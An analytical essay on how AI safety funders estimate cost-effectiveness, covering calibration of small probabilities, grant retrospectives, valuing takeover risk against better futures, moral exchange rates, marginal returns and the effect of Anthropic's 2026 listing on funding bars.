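A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. A funder who counts basis points has the harder task of telling a probability of one in 10,000 from one of two in 10,000.

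Ordinary calibration records can't show whether estimates of such small probabilities are accurate. Suppose somebody forecasts 743 events and gives each a probability of one basis point (0.01%). The chance that none of them happens is 93% if the forecasts are right, and still 86% if the true probability is twice as high. The funder would need tens of thousands of resolved forecasts to tell these cases apart. And if a forecast extinction did happen, nobody would be left to learn from it.

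Some research on more common events is encouraging. Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that precision improved forecasters' accuracy most when they described very small probabilities. His example was distinguishing 5% from 2%. That helps with inputs like the chance that a candidate wins, but even 2% is 200 times as large as a basis point.

Other research suggests that people overestimate the probability of rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one reason, which is that estimates near zero have more room to be too high than too low, since a probability can't be negative. Suppose the true probability of an event is one in 10,000, and half of a group guesses ten times too high while the other half guesses ten times too low. Their average guess is about five times too high.

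People making BOTECs usually don't estimate such a small number directly. Neyman's 1 in 5,000 for a Bores victory, for example, was the product of much larger quantities. This is a sensible way to handle small probabilities. People can calculate the chance of winning a lottery even if they couldn't estimate it by intuition, but they get the inputs from the lottery's rules. Nobody has a track record of guessing how much one member improves Congress on AI, so breaking up the problem produces several numbers that are easier to argue about but still can't all be checked.

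### Looking back at grants

Grantmakers can at least check whether their grants went as they expected. When staff at Open Philanthropy recommended a grant, they could attach predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions across all their causes. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false.

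Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, only a little better than that. They were reasonably well calibrated, but their forecasts did little to separate events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Prieto says staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might have produced better ones. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, which could make the results look better than they were.

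Events in the lowest group of forecasts, which averaged 6%, happened 12% of the time. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a milder version of the same pattern in 198 forecasts about its own grants. Events to which its researchers gave an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time, while events they thought likely happened slightly less often than they expected. Both sets of forecasters therefore gave unlikely events too low a probability, which is the opposite of what the research on rare events describes. A funder can't apply a standard correction to small probabilities without knowing which mistake its own staff make.

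These forecasts are about whether a grantee hires staff or meets a deadline, so checking them doesn't test the conversion rates. A grantmaker could predict every milestone correctly and still misjudge the value of those milestones by a factor of a hundred.

The closest thing to a public review of small AI safety grants has a similar limit. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers 23 grants, many of them speculative, that the fund had made at least two years earlier. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee online and judged how the project had gone compared with expectations.

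| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, but Sempere could find little about six grants that accounted for 36% of the money. At first he took a lack of public results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest.

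Even the clearest success was hard to value. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere could count the views and estimate the price of each one at a few cents, but he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anybody to become a researcher or a donor, which he thought probably determined their value. His categories also rate projects against expectations, so a modest project and a potentially huge one score the same if both go to plan, and he has no separate category for projects that did harm.

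Sempere later had researchers estimate the value of larger AI safety grants, but this exercise collected opinions and didn't measure results. Most funders have also left few estimates to check against results. If a fund manager's guess in a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* is right, that fund has explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for at most a fifth of its grants.

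In a more useful review, the funder would record three estimates when it makes the grant: how many fellows will be placed, how many would have found jobs anyway, and the value of each. Two or three years later, it could check the first estimate directly and the second against a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. It still couldn't check the third, but it would know how much of the total error came from the first two.

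### Whether rough numbers are enough

The main reply to these doubts is that very rough numbers are enough if, as Stein-Perlman claims, kinds of grant differ in cost-effectiveness by far more than a factor of ten. In his example, a grantmaker who moves $1 million from a 1x grant to a newly discovered 10x project gains $9 million of value. Correctly funding a $1 million application worth 1.5x, or rejecting one worth 0.5x, gains only $0.5 million.

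The discovery can be worth more even if it is quite doubtful. Suppose the new project is worth 10x if the grantmaker is right about it and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is higher than the 1x grant's as long as the chance of being right is above 10%. At 15%, its expected gain is $0.5 million, the same as the gain from a close decision that is certain to be correct.

The argument also holds after correcting for the optimizer's curse. If true values and errors vary equally, an estimate of 10x shrinks to about 3.2x and an estimate of 1.5x shrinks to about 1.2x. The gains fall to $2.2 million and $0.22 million, so finding the apparent 10x project is still about ten times as valuable. If the errors are spread twice as widely as the true values, the gains fall to about $0.58 million and $0.08 million. The grantmaker should expect much less from either activity but should still put more effort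 into looking for 10x projects.

The argument is weaker when a grant can do harm. If a project is worth 10x when the grantmaker is right but does equal damage when the grantmaker is wrong, the chance of being right has to be above 55% for it to beat the 1x grant. Stein-Perlman allows for this by recommending quick bets when the worst result is wasted money and more care when the downside could be large. Since some people in the field think much past safety research backfired, a funder can't assume that such grants are rare.

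The funder can sometimes pay for better numbers. Stein-Perlman suggests that spending $1 million now might be worthwhile if it resolves much of the uncertainty about a $10 million opportunity next year. Suppose the opportunity has a 20% chance of being worth 10x and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected score is 2x, so funding it without the research gains $10 million of value over the bar. If the research reveals which outcome is true, the funder gains $90 million when the opportunity is worth 10x and can otherwise spend the money on grants at the bar. The expected gain is $18 million, or $17 million after paying for the research. This works only if research can resolve the uncertainty in time, which is more plausible for the cost per vote than for the value of having Bores in Congress.

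### Whether the tenfold differences are real

The reply depends on those differences being real, and funders mostly learn about them from the same uncertain estimates. Stein-Perlman cautions that many of his observations about grantmaking are a priori and that he doesn't have good feedback loops.

Estimation errors alone can make grants look very different. Suppose all grants are equally good, and a funder scores each one by multiplying four estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. About 62% of pairs will appear to differ by more than tenfold. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, the share is 43%, and with a factor of 1.3 it is about 4%. Many tenfold gaps are therefore evidence of real differences between grants only if the estimates are fairly precise.

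Some reasons to expect large gaps in cost-effectiveness don't depend on a BOTEC. Stein-Perlman notes that funders have already taken the best opportunities in some areas and are ignoring others. The law also prevents a foundation from moving its money into a congressional campaign, so a large difference between campaigns and research grants could last for years. But neither point shows how large the gaps are or which side of a gap a particular grant is on.

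A funder could test its estimates by having two people score the same grants without talking to each other. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the logarithms of their scores estimates *w*, the weight to give an estimate when correcting for the optimizer's curse. The funder would shrink 75x to 9x if the correlation were 0.5, and to 2.4x if it were 0.2. The true weight is probably lower than the correlation, because two people from the same community will share some mistakes.

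Neyman's and Stein-Perlman's estimates come close to a test of this kind for a single grant. Neyman put the Bores campaign at 16x to 20x, and Stein-Perlman put it at 75x. Both are far above the 1x for the next dollar to nonprofits, which supports the claim of a large gap. But a correlation requires more than one grant, some of Stein-Perlman's inputs were placeholders, and he thanked Neyman for suggestions on the post.

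Stein-Perlman also reports that almost all of his friends who know a lot about donating regret the donations they made until recently. He thinks that if they are well informed now, their current donations are many times better. He may be right, in which case research can uncover very large differences. But well-informed people would also have been wrong by a large factor until recently, and they have had little time to find out whether their new estimates are any better.

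## Whether one scale can hold different values

Better estimates wouldn't end every disagreement about a grant's score. Two funders could agree on how much a grant lowers the chance of AI takeover and still value the grant differently, because one of them thinks a takeover would be worse, cares more about animals, or gives less weight to people who may never be born. A funder who wants one scale for everything has to choose a number for each of these judgments.

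### How bad a takeover would be

The simple conversion of takeover risk into future-improvement, 1%/(1 − *p*), assumes that a future under AI takeover is worth nothing. Let *v* be the value of such a future as a fraction of the value of a future without takeover. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*) + *pv*, and cutting *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 − *v*). Dividing the gain by the starting value gives

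future-improvement from one point less takeover risk = 1% × (1 − *v*) / ((1 − *p*) + *pv*)

| Value of a takeover future (*v*) | *p* = 10% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53% | 0.63% | 0.91% |
| 0.2 | 0.87% | 1.18% | 2.86% |
| 0 | 1.11% | 1.67% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 1.76% | 3.75% | undefined |

The last cell has no number because someone with those beliefs expects the future to be worse than nothing and would prefer the Sun to explode. A percentage improvement on a negative total has no useful meaning. At a 40% chance of takeover, the same problem arises once *v* falls to −1.5.

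The choice of *v* can also reverse a ranking. Of the two $5 billion programmes described earlier, the first cuts takeover risk by one percentage point and the second makes futures without takeover 2% better. At *p* = 40% and *v* = 0, the second ranks higher, at 2x against 1.67x for the first. If *v* is −0.5 instead, the first ranks higher, at 3.75x against 3x. They tie when *v* is −0.2.

In *My cost effectiveness unit*, Stein-Perlman gives one reason to put *v* above zero and one to put it below, both heard from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. An AI that wants only paperclips might still do some good through acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate predict each other's behaviour and act as if they had made a bargain. But it might occupy parts of space that aliens would have used better. A reader asked why aliens would be better, since they could lose control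 to their own AI too.

Aliens can make a large difference to *v*. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Suppose they would then use half of the resources within our reach, that they would use them as well as people would, and that any civilisation from Earth would take half of the aliens' share. If the Sun exploded, aliens would put half of the resources to good use. If people spread through space, the two civilisations would together use all of the resources well. If a worthless AI spread instead, only the quarter left to the aliens would do any good. Compared with the explosion, people add a half and the AI subtracts a quarter, so *v* is −0.25/0.5, or −0.5.

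Other arguments support a higher *v*. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a scenario in which an AI that cares about people to some degree takes over without violence and leaves a flourishing human society on Earth, while it controls resources outside the solar system. The AI might use those resources for something worthless, for simulations of its enemies being tortured, or for an AI civilisation that flourishes on its own terms. *v* is an average over all such cases, so a value of zero could come from a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

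*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences should count AI systems' preferences, whether or not they match human ones. On that view, technical alignment work has no clear value. The argument is much weaker if alignment makes future beings more likely to be conscious.

*v* could be above 1, in which case preventing a takeover would make the future worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. A person who seized control of the world would probably be much less kind than average. But an AI takeover would show that the AI's training had failed, and the AI might pursue goals that nobody else would value at all. The comparison matters for *v* because some futures without AI takeover have a human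 dictator.

A funder who fixes *v* at zero also overlooks grants that might change it. At *p* = 40%, raising *v* from 0 to 0.1 is worth 6.7%, the same as cutting takeover risk by four percentage points.

### Better futures

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that making the future better if people survive may matter about as much as making survival more likely. He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe that would leave the future almost worthless. Flourishing is the value of the future if people survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

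In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of surviving is 80% and a future in which we survive is worth, on average, 10% of the best possible one, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Nobody expects to do either, but raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

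For small changes, one point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival at these numbers. On Stein-Perlman's scale, a point of survival is a 1.25% future-improvement and a point of flourishing is 10%. The ratio depends heavily on the starting values. If survival is 65% and flourishing is 50%, which Forethought also considers reasonable, a point of flourishing is worth only 1.3 points of survival.

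The low figure for flourishing is partly a moral judgement. MacAskill thinks a society like ours without its worst problems, which many people would consider close to ideal, could be only a tiny fraction as good as the best futures. Those futures might use resources far beyond the solar system and include many more beings with much better lives. Someone who thinks extra people and resources add little once everyone is doing well could accept all his factual claims and still put flourishing at 80%.

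Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as valuable as removing a 20% risk of catastrophe. Measured in basis points of catastrophe, however, the first would score zero and the second would score 2,000, worth $200 billion at Zhang's comfortable price. Stein-Perlman's unit can record both, but only if the funder is willing to estimate flourishing.

Forethought adds that survival may be worth less than it looks, because the worlds that need saving are probably badly run. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average flourishing is 10%. But if a grant prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world, so expected flourishing in the future it saved is only 1.9%. The grant is therefore about a fifth as valuable as the 10% average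 would suggest.

This correction assumes that the grant removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. If it instead removes one percentage point in each, it is equally likely to save either world, and the average stays at 10%. Forethought also mentions a reason to correct the other way. If AI can get more capability out of a given amount of computing, takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could achieve more.

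MacAskill names tractability as the strongest objection to his view. A company can work on alignment alone, but rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems usually need governments to agree. Some of the questions will also arise only once AI is very capable, when early work may no longer apply. David Manheim (2025) goes further in *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, arguing that improving future value is significantly less tractable than reducing existential risk, because long-term trajectories are complex and we have little evidence about what would change them.

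At eight to one, a flourishing grant can match a survival grant by moving flourishing only an eighth as far per dollar as the survival grant moves survival. But nobody knows how to measure either change. Forethought's suggestions include testing AI systems for secret loyalty to one leader and writing expiry dates into major new laws, so that an early decision doesn't bind people forever. A funder can check whether a law has an expiry date, but can't tell how much the date adds to flourishing.

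### When the danger doesn't end

Forethought's model holds the chance of surviving later centuries fixed. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad asks how much surviving this century is worth if later centuries are just as dangerous. He challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Many people who hold this view also think the risk is very high, and Thorstad argues that the two beliefs are in tension.

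His Simple Model, which comes from Toby Ord, gives every century the same value, *C*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Adding up the centuries that people can expect to reach gives

expected value of the future = *C* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

With a 20% risk, the future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Suppose a grant halves this century's risk from 20% to 10% and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Surviving this century is worth *C*/*r*, or five centuries including this one, so the extra 10 percentage points of survival are worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *C*, and removing all of it is worth one century. Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points,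 however, is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-basis-point reduction is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

None of this changes the percentage conversion, so a one-point cut in a 20% risk is still a 1.25% future-improvement. But it greatly changes how that improvement compares with good done now. In the model, this century's share of the future's expected value equals the risk, *r*, so making this century 1% better is a 0.2% future-improvement when the risk is 20% and 0.001% when the risk is 0.1%. Malaria nets should therefore count for more on this scale to someone who thinks the risk is high than to someone who thinks it is low.

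The grants could still be very cost-effective. At a constant 20% risk and 8 billion people, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about 400 million years of life. At Zhang's $100 million per basis point, each year of life costs 25 cents, far below the roughly $50 allowed under Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical numbers, but it doesn't show that AI safety is less cost-effective than global health unless a basis point actually costs much more than Zhang's figure.

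Thorstad tries several changes that might rescue the larger claim. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half of the present century's value instead of a tenth. Even a grant that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century. The time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high for a while and then falls to a very low level, does rescue the claim. The values below, from *High risk, low reward*, show the benefit, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

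| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be tiny. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts the usual reasons to expect this. People may become wiser, but he sees no sign of a large enough change. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but he thinks new technology causes most of the risk, and safety technology can be dangerous too. He accepts that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks.

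He sets aside the reason most relevant to AI safety, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting in charge a single body that could manage every other risk. He says this question is too difficult to cover in the same paper. A funder who thinks AI will either cause a catastrophe or make later ones very unlikely can therefore accept his mathematics and still expect a long future.

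Such a funder doesn't need to be confident of being in the bottom left cell of the table, because a 10% chance of it adds 16 centuries to the expected value, far more than all the pessimistic cases. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. But the expected value then depends on how much weight the funder gives to one favourable case, and the later risk in that case is a guess about civilisations that don't exist yet.

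### Exchange rates for animals and future people

A funder who wants to include animals needs another conversion rate. Suppose a $1 million campaign would keep 2 million hens out of cages for a year. At Coefficient Giving's health bar, $1 million should buy about 20,000 years of healthy human life. The campaign meets that bar if a hen's year out of a cage is worth at least 1% of a healthy human year. At 0.1% it does a tenth as much good as the bar requires, and at 10% it does ten times as much. Researchers can study how much hens suffer in cages, but they can't measure how much that suffering should count compared with a person's.

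The same problem arises with future people, but the numbers are larger. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point averts about 22 million DALYs for people alive today. If survival would bring another 10,000 years with 8 billion people alive at any time, the same reduction is also worth 8 billion years of future life. A funder who values a future person's year at 1% of a present person's would count that as 80 million years, nearly four times the benefit to everyone alive today. Present people account for most of the benefit only if the weight is below about 0.3%, so a funder can't balance the two groups with a modest discount.

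Some donors avoid setting an exchange rate between values by relying on a factual belief. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, a donor is 95% confident that long-run work focused on animals is important and 99% confident that it is far more neglected than work on human existential risk. The donor still thinks there is a 65% chance that work on existential risk is the better use of money at current funding levels, mainly because animals would probably do well in a world with friendly AI. The donor would need an exchange rate if that belief were wrong.

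### A budget for each outlook

Coefficient Giving uses worldview diversification, an approach it adopted when it was called Open Philanthropy. It divides its money among several moral outlooks, and each part can have its own unit and funding bar, as the farm animal team already does. One budget might buy healthy years for people alive now, another better lives for animals, and a third improvements to the long-run future. The foundation then doesn't have to decide how many hens equal a basis point, and a small change in one exchange rate doesn't move the entire budget.

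A funder that gives each outlook its own budget still has to decide how large each budget is. If every outlook gets an equal share, the split depends on how finely the funder divides the outlooks. Separating concern for animals into farmed and wild animals, for example, gives that concern two shares instead of one. Shares based on how much the funder believes each outlook ignore that one outlook may have far better grants available. If shares depend on the quality of the grants, the funder has to compare grants across outlooks, which separate budgets were supposed to avoid.

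Separate bars still imply an exchange rate. A foundation that pays up to $50 for a DALY and up to $100 million for a basis point acts as if a basis point were worth 2 million DALYs. Counting only people alive today, a basis point is worth about 22 million DALYs. So someone who cares only about those people should want to move money from the health budget to the risk budget, unless they distrust the estimate of what $100 million buys. In that case, the separate budgets mainly guard against a doubtful estimate rather than reflect different moral outlooks.

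Separate budgets can also miss grants that are worth funding jointly. Suppose a pandemic project costs $20 million, averts 250,000 DALYs and reduces risk by 0.12 of a basis point. The health manager would pay up to $12.5 million for it and the risk manager up to $12 million, so each rejects it. If they split the cost, each would pay $10 million, which is less than the project is worth to either of them. The managers will find such grants only if they tell each other which ones they reject.

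### Several outlooks in one calculation

A funder can also include several outlooks by treating the choice between them as a case of moral uncertainty. The funder gives each outlook a probability of being right, scores every grant by each one, and adds up the scores weighted by those probabilities. The pandemic project would then get credit for both of its benefits at once. The Cross-Cause Fund at Rethink Priorities combines its outlooks in one model, though it doesn't simply take an average.

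A funder can add scores from different moral theories only if the scores are in comparable units, and moral theories don't come with a common unit. Suppose a health grant scores 10 points under outlook A and 1 under outlook B, while an AI grant scores 4 under A and 1,000 under B. If a funder is 90% confident in A and 10% in B, and weights the scores accordingly, the health grant gets 9.1 and the AI grant gets 103.6. The AI grant comes out ahead because B uses bigger numbers, but the funder has no obvious reason to think that a point means the same under both outlooks.

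One fix is to rescale each outlook so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The health grant then wins by 0.9 to 0.1. Suppose a third applicant appears whose project scores −50 points under A and no better than the health grant under B. Including it widens A's range, so the gap between the health and AI grants shrinks to a tenth of that range. The AI grant now wins by 0.91 to 0.90, because of an application that ranks last or tied for last under both outlooks. Other ways of rescaling avoid this result, but the funder has to choose one, and that choice amounts to setting the exchange rate.

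### Grants that some people think do harm

The hardest grants to place on a common scale are those that some people would pay to prevent. Thorstad's example is research on deflecting asteroids, which could save humanity from a collision. Some of the people who worry most about existential risk oppose it because they think somebody is more likely to use the technology to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. AI safety has a similar dispute about research that makes models easier to control, because that also makes them more useful and quicker to develop.

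Suppose a funder estimates that a $10 million research grant would remove 0.3 of a basis point of risk through better control and add 0.2 by speeding up AI. The net benefit is 0.1 of a basis point, at a cost of $100 million per basis point. If the true reduction is 30% smaller than estimated and the true increase 30% larger, the grant adds 0.05 of a basis point of risk. If both errors run the other way, it removes 0.25, at $40 million per basis point. The result is this sensitive because the funder is subtracting one guess from another of similar size. Errors of 30% would barely matter in most back-of-the-envelope calculations.

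People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether a project's value is positive or negative. For example, a project might bring advanced AI forward by one week and add 0.1 of a basis point to the risk of extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, the project would save about 115,000 people and cause 80,000 deaths in expectation. Someone who counts only people alive today should approve it, but someone who also counts the next 10,000 years should try to stop it, because the added risk amounts to a loss of 800 million expected years of life.

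Forethought warns that some of its proposals for better futures may conflict with reducing existential risk. One is to speed up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't come to dominate the world. A funder focused on flourishing might support that, while one focused on preventing AI takeover might prefer to slow AI development everywhere.

If two managers at the same foundation have separate budgets, one could spend $5 million on speeding up AI while the other spends $5 million on slowing it down. Both would probably be happier if they put the $10 million into something they both value, such as testing AI systems for secret loyalties. To notice this, each manager would have to score the other's grants as well as their own, and be allowed to give negative scores.

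## What one more dollar achieves

Even a funder that has settled its values and trusts its estimates needs to know what its own money changes. The average good a field does per dollar can be a poor guide to what another dollar would add, particularly if someone else would have supplied that dollar anyway.

### The average dollar and the next one

In Stein-Perlman's illustration, the average dollar given to AI safety nonprofits scores 10x but the next one scores only 1x, because 1% more money adds just 0.1% more value. That 0.1 is an elasticity, the percentage rise in value for each 1% rise in spending, and in general

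marginal score = average score × elasticity

Stein-Perlman says that average cost-effectiveness is usually 1.5 to 50 times marginal cost-effectiveness, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.67 and 0.02. If the nonprofits average 10x, the cost-effectiveness of their next dollar could therefore be from 6.7x down to 0.2x.

He has reasons to expect falling returns. The best people and projects tend to get money first, and the field has already done some of its easiest work. But he gives no data for either end of the range, and he says he has no good rule for estimating marginal returns from average returns.

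As a rough check, the logarithmic model of AI safety careers implies that the ratio of average to marginal value is close to the natural logarithm of the number of people in the field, which is 5.9 for 350 people and 9.2 for 10,000. A funder should therefore expect a ratio of about ten if returns are logarithmic. A ratio of 50 would require returns to fall much faster. That might happen at a single organisation that has already hired everyone suited to its work, but it is harder to believe of a whole field.

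For a project that doesn't exist yet, average cost-effectiveness can be the right measure. The imagined super PAC averages 5x on its first $50 million. A funder with $50 million should compare that with what the same sum would add at the nonprofits, which is just under 1x per dollar at an elasticity of 0.1. The nonprofits' 10x average is the wrong comparison because it includes work that will happen anyway. Once the super PAC has its $50 million, though, its 5x average is little help in deciding whether to give it $10 million more.

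### Why one funder may need several bars

A bar depends on what else the money could do, and some money has fewer uses. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises setting different bars for different donors, because a flexible donor usually has better unfunded options than one who avoids unusual projects or has legal constraints. Suppose an adviser works with three sources of money:

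| Source | Best use still unfunded | Fund a research grant worth 2x? |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable money that can't pay for advocacy | 1x | Yes |
| Unrestricted money | 4x | No |
| Small political gifts | 20x | No |

The research grant, worth 2x, is a good use of the restricted donor's money, which would otherwise go to something worth 1x, but a poor use of $1 million from the unrestricted donor, which could achieve 4x elsewhere. On these numbers, the adviser should be willing to trade up to four restricted dollars for one unrestricted dollar.

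Tax deductions widen the gap between charitable and political gifts. A donor who pays 40% tax and can deduct charitable gifts gives up only $600,000 of after-tax income to give a charity $1 million. A political gift of $1 million isn't deductible, so it costs the donor the full amount and has to do about 1.7 times as much good per dollar to be equally attractive.

How quickly a donor can commit money also matters. Stein-Perlman would much rather have $300,000 of his own to give than advise a sensible, flexible donor with the same amount, because some projects need a commitment before anyone has time to write a memo and arrange a call. With his own budget, he can promise the money immediately and often find another donor to pay it later.

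A dollar's value can also depend on who gives it. A Coefficient Giving staff member, commenting on the organisation's 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, notes that many grantees want a wider range of funders and that money from elsewhere is scarcer. A grantee that depends on Coefficient Giving for most of its budget might prefer $500,000 from another funder to $600,000 more from Coefficient Giving.

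### What an earlier dollar was worth

The value of a donated dollar also depends on when it is given. When Stein-Perlman converts Zhang's 2021 prices to his own unit, he suggests that a dollar donated in late 2021 might have been worth four at the start of 2026, depending on the area and on how well informed the donor was. At that rate, Zhang's comfortable price of $100 million per basis point becomes $400 million in 2026 money, and its score falls from 0.83x to about 0.2x. A funder who still uses $100 million as a bar has therefore unintentionally become four times as strict.

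A fourfold fall over about four years is a fall of roughly 29% a year. If the guess is right, a donor who waited and chose equally well would have needed to earn about 40% a year on investments to do as much good as by giving in 2021.

But a donor who waits may choose better grants. Suppose a donor can give $1 million now to grants worth 2x, or invest it at 10% a year and give $1.21 million in two years. If two years of study would let the donor find grants worth 4x at today's prices, waiting is better unless the value of a dollar falls by more than 59% in the meantime. Stein-Perlman thinks uninformed donors who expect to learn more should generally wait. Coefficient Giving, which already has experienced staff, draws the opposite conclusion for itself. It argues that resources received today are worth more than those received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

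### The Anthropic money

The largest change in 2026 was Anthropic's stock market listing in November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, its charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion at the share price of $87.64 on 23 November. They come from three sources:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company wholly owns, has shares worth about $74 billion and no announced timetable for giving the money away.
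- Employees have pledged an estimated $21 billion of their own shares at that price.
- The company's match on those pledges, up to three shares for each one given, would add about $49 billion.

The total had fallen by $12 billion in two trading days. It excludes the seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company describes that promise in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

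Little of this money can reach grantees soon. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some founders' shares may stay locked for a year. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

Nobody has published a split by cause, so the share for AI safety is a guess. The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the Public Benefit Fund might make payments to people whose jobs AI affects, and that its shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. If the fund supports AI safety, it will add research money without directly adding political money, and the two bars will move further apart.

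Spending has already risen. Entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, and the 2026 total overstates yearly spending because it includes multi-year grants, such as Coefficient Giving's recent grant of $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI.

To see what this does to the bar, suppose the elasticity stays constant as the field grows. Starting from Stein-Perlman's 2% for $1 billion, the next dollar scores

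10x × *e* × (spending / $1 billion)^(*e* − 1)

where *e* is the elasticity. The last two rows of the table assume that AI safety gets 5% or 20% of the $40 billion a year that, as Stan reported, Berger expects from new AI wealth. Those shares are only for illustration.

| Yearly spending | *e* = 0.02 | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1B | 0.2x | 1x | 6.7x |
| $1.8B | 0.11x | 0.59x | 5.5x |
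| $3.8B | 0.054x | 0.30x | 4.3x |
| $9.8B | 0.021x | 0.13x | 3.1x |

Growth to $9.8 billion divides the value of the next dollar by nearly eight if the elasticity is 0.1, and by about two if it is 0.67. Nobody has measured the elasticity, yet it makes a larger difference than the growth does at every level of spending.

The formula also assumes a fixed set of opportunities, but a funder can create new ones. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to propose bigger plans and recruits founders for organisations it thinks should exist. If this works, the elasticity may be higher over several years than over one, because a field that can't use another $1 billion this year might be able to use it in 2029.

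A funder that expects new money to lower its bar should lower the bar before the money arrives. Suppose the next dollar scores 0.59x today and will score 0.30x in two years. A dollar saved until then at 10% a year would achieve 0.36x, so the funder should make any grant that scores above 0.36x now. If there is an even chance that the new money never comes and the score stays at 0.59x, a saved dollar would achieve 0.54x on average, and the funder has much less reason to spend early. Coefficient Giving is already spending faster, both on AI and in other areas. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expects more money for global health, so bars may fall in several causes at the same time.

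*Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy …* points out another problem for donors who hold AI shares. When Anthropic does well, the donors who care about the long-run future are rich, so each extra dollar matters less. Suppose a share will be worth $40 or $160 with equal probability, and that AI safety spending will be four times as high in the $160 case. At an elasticity of 0.1, a dollar does 29% as much good in the $160 case as in the $40 case. Donating the share does as much good on average as $43 would in the $40 case, while donating $100 in cash does as much as $64 would. The share's expected price is also $100, so the cash does about 50% more good. The post treats this as the smaller of two reasons to sell. The larger is the better returns its author expects from other investments, which some of the author's collaborators dispute.

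### When staff are scarcer than money

None of these bars applies to money that grantmakers don't have time to grant. According to the recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and if the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes ungranted for another year.

That gives a rough estimate of a grantmaker's value in dollars. If a donated dollar loses 29% of its value in a year and earns 10% in the meantime, delaying $30 million in grants by a year wastes about 22% of the money, or more than $6 million. This estimate is only as reliable as the guess about falling value, and it assumes that the grants just meet the funding bar. The loss is larger if a good grantmaker finds projects well above the bar.

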